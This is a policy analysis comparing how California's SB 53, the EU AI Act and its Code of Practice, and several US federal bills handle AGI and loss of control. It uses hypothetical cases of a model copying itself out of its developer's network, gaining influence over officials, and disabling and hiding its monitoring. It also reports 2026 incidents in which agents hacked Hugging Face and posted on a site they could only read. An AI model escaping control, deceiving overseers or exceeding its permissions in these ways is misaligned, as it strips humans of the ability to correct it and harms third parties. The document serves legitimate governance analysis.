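| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

### Three invented events under SB 53

Three invented events show how far the definition reaches. In each of them a large developer has trained a model above the compute threshold.

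If an AI model copied itself out of its developer's network and wrecked the records of several hospitals and banks in one attack, causing $1.2 billion of damage, the incident would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. The model would have evaded control, and the damage would exceed $1 billion. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if patients were in imminent danger. The state could also fine the developer if it had broken its own safety framework, but SB 53 does not require developers to have a way to shut a model down.

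The event would fall outside the definition if the facts were slightly different. A fall in share prices does not count as damage, so if $300 million of the total were lost stock value, the remaining $900 million would be below the threshold. Twelve unconnected attacks costing $100 million each would not count either, unless one of them hurt enough people. The developer might also argue that the risk was not foreseeable.

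**A model slowly gains influence.** Ministries and companies rely on the model for advice, and over ten years it steers appointments and contracts until officials can no longer overrule it in practice. Toner described a similar gradual loss of power to senators. This is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because no single incident has killed anyone or destroyed property. The developer must still publish a framework and a release report, as for any frontier model, but neither has to address this danger. It has no incident to report unless the model also deceives it in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it. SB 53 would not protect an employee who warned the state about the trend alone, though California's general whistleblower statute might help if the company had broken some other rule.

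**An internal model automates AI research.** A company uses a model it never releases to design and train the model's successor. Before any harm occurs, SB 53 requires the company's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of these risks, but the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's records law. The company does not have to publish a release report, because it has not released the model. Automating research is not itself a reportable incident, however fast capabilities grow. SB 1047 would have banned the internal use if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

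The revenue test creates a further gap. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales, such as one that aimed to build superintelligence before selling any product, could automate its research without publishing a framework or sending any summaries.

### How the law fits the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was closest to the first hypothetical event, but it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It would count as a critical safety incident only if it met two conditions, both open to dispute: the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and the hacking test they were taking was not designed to elicit that behaviour.

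In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, two legal grounds that predate SB 53. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

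The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, OpenAI did not make public most of the early warnings that a regulator would want to see. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report them, because its definition of an incident depends heavily on injury or very large losses.

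In August 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt.

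### Is a definition of harm enough?

Defining the risk by the harm it causes spares courts from deciding what AGI is, and judges have long experience of counting injuries and valuing property. The definition has also proved politically durable, since three legislatures have adopted the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the Illinois law calls the result a de facto national standard, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

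Supporters of SB 53 also defend its light duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave society exposed. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. This defence is reasonable if there is time to collect that evidence and pass another law, but weaker if AI research speeds up as much as Amodei fears.

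It is also unclear whether the state would notice a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should make breaches easier to detect from 2028.

Critics who think these laws miss AGI can point out that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the slow gain of influence. They can also object that an accident seriously injuring 51 people and one ending civilisation both count as catastrophic risks, and that a developer would face the same maximum fine for failing to plan for either. The laws do more than require companies to report disasters afterwards, because the frameworks make them look for dangers in advance. But each company chooses the level of capability at which it starts to treat a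 model as dangerous.

Adding the term AGI to SB 53 would do little to close these gaps. SB 1047 had a shutdown duty, a ban and a catch-all without using the term. Legislators could close most of the gaps by counting near misses as incidents, removing the single-incident rule and attaching specific duties to automated AI research. Singer and colleagues list better incident reporting and a response to recursive self-improvement among California's unfinished tasks. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

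On September 4, 2026, Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York laws, and Daniel Didech of Illinois wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the leading companies to immediately negotiate a pact on the pace of development and to let third parties verify it.

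## The European Union: loss of control as a systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, about two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Most of it concerns uses of AI such as biometric identification, but one chapter covers the large models from which AGI might develop. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A 2025 Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of these risks and sets out how companies should address it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it goes further than California's SB 53.

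### Which models the Act covers

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, which reproduces that part of the Act, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is a far lower bar than AGI because it does not require comparison with human ability. Neither this definition nor the rule that identifies the riskiest models uses the term AGI.

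The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the American state laws, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Harm below the state laws' thresholds can therefore count, but it is harder to predict what a court would include.

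The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This authority, which California lacks, could be useful now that developers are training strong models with less computing power.

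The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, since far more models may soon pass it.

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act mentions unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) paraphrases this as "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". Recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the law but impose no duties. Article 55, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, is binding. It requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the development, sale or use of their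 models, but does not single out loss of control.

### What the Code adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the Act. Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

The drafting reopened the dispute between people worried about extinction and those worried about present harms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether "systemic risk" should centre on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The compromise favoured the first group. Companies must consider a broad range of risks but must always assess four, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive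 hacking and harmful manipulation.

The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The Code's list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. It also includes models autonomously creating or improving AI models, so the definition covers recursive self-improvement.

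This definition does not require any deaths, so it would arguably cover the slow gain of influence that SB 53 leaves out. The wording is still abstract, however. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* objects that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what loss of control means in practice.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission and has four weeks to finalise a safety framework, which must in any case be ready two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy. The framework must include the company's forecast of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now.

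The company then identifies the model's risks. It might conclude that some dangers do not apply, but it must always include loss of control. It has to write scenarios for each risk, for example one in which the model finds a flaw in its test environment and copies itself to rented servers.

The company then analyses the risk. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. It uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

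To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the model with risk tiers that it defines itself, based on capabilities it can measure. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, the company might set its first tier at escaping a weak test environment with hints, and its second at escaping a secure one unaided. If the model reaches only the first, the company may judge the risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin in case its tests missed something. The company must use tiers for loss of control, though it may use other criteria for some other risks if tiers do not suit them.

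If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict or recall it. This is the nearest European equivalent of the ban in SB 1047, and it also applies to models that a company uses only internally. But the company decides what is acceptable, as it does under SB 53. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for giving companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into effective risk management.

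The safeguards might include monitoring what the model does, releasing it first to vetted users, or defending against its attempts to disable other safeguards. The company must also protect the model from theft, including by its own staff, unless a more capable model is already free to download.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report must also disclose whether the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, which could give the regulator an early sign of automated AI research. After release, independent evaluators get free access to the model, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.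 The public sees at most a summary of the framework and the report.

### Who signed, and what later amendments changed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Joana Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it can choose how.

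*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code as giving signatories who follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they were complying with the Act. In July 2026, however, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). One of its recitals states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and if it is, companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

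The Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to AGI, and left them almost unchanged.

### Does it matter that no article names loss of control?

A company that wanted to ignore loss of control would have to argue that it is not a systemic risk. That argument would probably fail, because Recital 110 and the Code both indicate that it is one. In August 2026 the Commission also included loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 therefore amounts to a binding duty on loss of control, even though it does not use the phrase.

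The Code's detailed measures are less binding than Article 55 itself, which does not mention risk tiers, a rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable, or free access for outside evaluators. Meta, which has not signed the Code, can try to comply with Article 55 without these measures, and a signatory could presumably withdraw.

It makes sense to put details in a code because experts can revise it much faster than the EU can amend a law. The drafters suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A definition written into the law in 2024 could soon have become obsolete. But the EU could have named loss of control in Article 55 and left the procedure to the Code, which would have settled the question of scope and kept the flexibility.

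The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is weaker on loss of control. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its treaty commits governments to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. Critics say it leaves out existential risk. A government could treat loss of control as a threat to all three, but the convention does not require it to. Each country may also decide how the treaty applies to private companies, which build the most capable models.

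### Enforcement since August 2026

Until this summer the Commission could do little if a company refused to cooperate. In May it met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, while OpenAI volunteered access to one of its models. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to fix a model or take it off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

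The Omnibus also let the AI Office enter companies' premises in the EU and examine their records, but only when it is supervising AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, and not the models they run on.

A small staff exercises these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the work.

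The test incidents in July gave the AI Office its first big case. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public heard, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

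In September the Commission began looking into another incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a German website for software developers that they only had permission to read. OpenAI had filed an incident report. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This limits the usefulness of a duty to report incidents, because developers cannot report what they have not noticed.

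The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On November 6, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and which had happened in Europe.

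The Act may not apply to these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* doubt that it covers what happened. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but thinks they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

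On that reading, the law would apply only after control had failed, which is late for a rule meant to prevent that failure. Article 55 offers a better basis because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, so a developer could argue that Article 55 does not yet apply. The Code's rule against proceeding covers development, which would fill the gap for signatories, but the Code is voluntary. The exemption in the Council of Europe's convention is better in this respect because it does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

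The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. People familiar with the matter said it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

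## US federal bills of 2024 and 2025 that ordered studies and tests

Congress passed nothing like the EU's AI Act in 2024 or 2025, but a few senators wrote bills about the most advanced AI. Two of these bills refer to AGI or superintelligence, terms that the EU's Act avoids. S. 2604, from July 2025, told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, which it treats largely as a military capability that the United States or an enemy might acquire. A version of the bill became law as part of the annual defence act. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would make developers submit their models to the Energy Department for tests, partly to find out whether superintelligence is approaching. The bill treats superintelligence as a possible threat to humanity.

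### The call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave official backing to the military view of AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on trade with China and national security. The top recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, modelled on the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

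The commission also recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that requires suppliers to fill government orders before others.

Neither step concerns safety, although the heads of several likely contractors had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The commission's definition of AGI is also unclear. The commission first describes systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains, then says they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is of superintelligence, so the commission was proposing a race to AGI without settling what would count as reaching it.

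The recommendation was not binding. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and reported that people in both parties widely wanted to outcompete China, when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

### S. 2604: a steering committee for AGI

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced a far more modest bill on July 31, 2025. It had one Democratic co-sponsor, according to AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defines AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence" in most cognitive tasks, as distinct from narrow systems built for specific jobs. This is close to the usual definition, but the word "potential" makes it broader, because a system could qualify before it had matched human intelligence.

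The bill gave the defence secretary until April 1, 2026, to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, and its members would include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The committee would have five tasks:

- analyse the models and technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new chip designs;
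- assess how adversaries are progressing towards it;
- analyse its military uses and implications;
- write a strategy for adopting it, with ethical guardrails, measurable goals and ways to pay for it;
- plan defences against an adversary that uses it.

The committee's findings would go to Congress by January 31, 2027, and would be public except for a classified annex. The committee would expire on December 31, 2027.

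The explicit threat in this list is an enemy with AGI. The tasks do not include studying whether the American military could control an AGI of its own, though that question might have come up under the ethical guardrails.

S. 2604 would have required nothing of AI developers, and some might have profited from it. The committee would have had to consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees in its strategy, so a company building AGI could have sold to the Pentagon or borrowed from it.

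### What the defence act kept

S. 2604 never got out of the Armed Services Committee, to which it was referred on the day Rounds introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025). Its contents instead became law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year to set defence policy. The Senate approved its version 77 to 20 on October 9, and leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a common text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025.

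The committee appears in section 1535 as the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, with the same leaders and dates as in S. 2604. The term AGI is still in the committee's tasks but no longer in its name, and the definition of AGI is gone. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the defence bill still contained the definition.

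The negotiators also changed the tasks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires the committee to formulate a policy for managing the risks of systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. Its strategy must contain guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". It must also assess whether people can override AI through technical, policy or other controls. The enacted text omits the loans and purchase commitments. It uses the term AGI less than S. 2604 did but deals more directly with human control.

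Leaving AGI undefined does less harm here than it would in a law that fines companies, because no developer needs to know whether section 1535 applies to it. But the committee can now choose its own definition. If it defined AGI as a machine that beats the sharpest human minds at everything, as the US-China commission did, it could more easily conclude that AGI was too distant to need much preparation. S. 2604's definition would have made that conclusion harder to reach.

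People with different aims support the committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, presents it as preparation for future AI risks. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sees it mainly as a way to keep up with China. In a letter of March 3, 2026, he suggested six subjects for it to study, all involving China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

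One of the six subjects is recursive self-improvement. Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that capabilities grow rapidly, and whether this could give one side an enduring lead. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* four months later worried that people might be unable to control the result of the same process. Banks also asked how to detect secret data centres from signs such as power use and chip shipments. Any international limit on AI would need similar methods to catch cheating.

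### Whether the committee has met

There seems to be no public record of whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by June 30, 2026, that showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met, and no news of it appears to have emerged since. This does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it does not have to announce either step and the report is not due until January 31, 2027.

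The committee may achieve little, however. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet at least once every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before it reports. Basumallik and colleagues also worry that its members, some of the busiest officials in the Pentagon, will delegate the work to subordinates who write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the difficult questions. But they add that similar committees have sometimes led to action, for example on autonomous systems, and that Congress could press this one to act on its findings during the 11 months between its report and its expiry.

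The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that another Pentagon AI council, the Responsible AI Working Council, held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible for the council had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. The council had no charter specifying how often it should meet, whereas Section 1535 sets a minimum meeting frequency for the steering committee.

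The Pentagon's priorities may matter more than the number of meetings. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Kraus quotes, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The committee will have to recommend guardrails to a department that has already decided in general terms to favour speed.

The next defence act could add to the Pentagon's work on AGI. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists two proposals from March. One would add China's progress towards AGI to a yearly report on the Chinese military, and the other would make the chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

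### S. 5616: a power to block releases

Other senators wanted to regulate the companies. On December 19, 2024, Republican Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

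The bill covered models available to American users that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology or hacking. Before release, a developer would have had to run tests designed by the office and send it the results. The office could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and prohibited its release if the risks to national security were too high. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Breaking any of the bill's rules could have cost up to $1 million a day.

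These severe powers would have applied only to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill expressly barred the office from requiring tests for anything else. The office would also have measured risk against what a person could do without the model. That is a sensible way to judge whether a chatbot helps a terrorist, but it is of little use for judging a system that acts against its operators' wishes. Loss of control could have come up only in a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", which the office would have sent to Congress every two years.

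The bill's duties extended to the hardware. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners of data centres capable of at least 10^20 operations per second would have had to report where they were. At its theoretical maximum, a data centre at that limit could reach the bill's training threshold in less than two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

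Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before the end of that Congress, so it had almost no chance of passing. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as S. 5616 but covers many more dangers, including loss of control.

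It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- it can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

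The bill sets the required ability at the level of AGI, since an AI only has to match people. The third characteristic makes danger part of the definition. An AI that outperformed every scientist but could not alter itself would not count as superintelligence under this bill. But "potentially" and "plausibly" are weak conditions, and officials could argue that almost any very capable agent with access to its own code meets them.

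The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. Its definition includes an AI system subverting oversight or shutdown and pursuing goals its designers did not intend, but also any behaviour "contrary to its instruction", such as a chatbot answering in French after a user's company has told it to use English. The bill calls for data on how likely each model is to cause such incidents. Every model on the market would be almost certain to cause them, so testers would need a scale of severity, which the bill does not supply.

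The bill groups loss of control with other "adverse AI incidents". These include scheming (deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities), threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary will turn the AI into a weapon, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Company leaders put little emphasis on jobs in their warnings, but Hawley and Blumenthal listed harm to labour markets alongside loss of control.

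### The tests and the plan for Congress

The Energy Department would have to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would run classified tests, including attacks by red teams (testers who act as skilled adversaries). It would give developers a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. These duties would begin when a company took steps to start training. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. California's SB 53, by contrast, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

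Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* overstates the bill's requirements when it says the bill would force developers to submit their models for testing before release. The bill requires developers to participate and supply information before they release a model, but it does not explicitly require the tests to be finished by then, and no test result would block the release.

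Hawley and Blumenthal left that decision to a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to cover standards, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware, and evaluate whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization", meaning government ownership. The bill gives the department no power to nationalise anything. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

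SB 53's supporters defend the same strategy of collecting evidence before writing rules, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials much better evidence, because they could test the models themselves instead of reading the companies' summaries. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the bill an exciting step towards preventing existential risks and finds only small faults in it.

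Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money. It also argues that compulsory disclosure with heavy fines amounts to regulation, and that the programme would certainly grow into more active regulation. The sponsors might not object, since they ask for a permanent framework. The lack of money is a more serious problem, because a department without enough expert testers could produce reports that make unsafe models look safe.

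The threshold is another weakness, because the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

### One model under each text

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is no better than earlier ones at helping with weapons or hacking, but it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it and hides that it has done so.

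Section 1535 of the defence act would not affect the company directly. If the company sold the model to the Pentagon, the steering committee's work might eventually lead to contract terms about human override.

Under S. 5616, the company would have tested for weapons and cyber risks and sent the results to an office in the Commerce Department. The office could have stopped a release, but it could not have required a test for the behaviour that makes this model dangerous.

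Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could obtain the model's weights and test for this behaviour, which counts as both scheming and loss of control. It would then report its findings to the company and recommend safeguards, but the company could still release the model unchanged.

| | Section 1535, from S. 2604 | S. 5616 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
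| AGI or superintelligence | Names AGI but does not define it | Names neither | Names and defines superintelligence |
| Who has the main duties | The Pentagon | Developers, chip sellers, cloud providers and data-centre owners | Developers and the Energy Department |
| Can officials block a release? | No | Yes, over weapons or cyber risks | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| Fine | None | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
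| Strongest treatment | Order to study | Binding duty | Binding duty |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force until December 31, 2027 | Expired in January 2025 | In committee |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have counted as a loss-of-control scenario under the Risk Evaluation Act, because OpenAI's agents went far beyond what anyone had asked of them. The bill has no general requirement to report incidents, so the Energy Department would have had to ask OpenAI about the attack. But if the models were above the bill's threshold, the department's testers might have seen signs of such behaviour earlier, because the programme also covers unreleased models.

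If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the Energy Department would have had to start the programme by December 28, 2025, and send Congress its first plan by September 24, 2026. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it before then.

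## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's rival draft

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials test a dangerous model but not stop its release. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. It covers loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, though it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Anthropic has since offered Congress its own draft, under which only a federal judge could halt a model. Both proposals would also override some state laws, which has drawn most of the opposition.

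### The June draft

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft covers subjects as varied as school lessons on AI and liquid cooling, but its first part would regulate frontier models. That part would apply to developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

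The draft took its definition of catastrophic risk largely from California's SB 53, including the thresholds for casualties and damage and the item on models that evade control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft left out SB 53's condition that the harm come from a single incident. Without that condition, the draft might have covered a series of smaller attacks.

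The draft names loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers would have to report within 15 days. It does not define the term or require that anyone be hurt, whereas SB 53 counts loss of control only if it injures or kills someone.

Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Every six months the auditor would check whether the company was following the law and its own safety framework. It would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which Illinois does not require of its auditors.

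Nobody could have suspended a model simply because it was dangerous. An auditor that found a company's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had seven days to tell the attorney general, who could then have asked a court to make the company comply.

### The bill of July 23

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill keeps only the core of the June draft, the rules for frontier models, and divides developers into three groups.

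| Developer | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents and publish a report on each new model it releases |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and have a yearly audit of whether it does |
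| Very large | Had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

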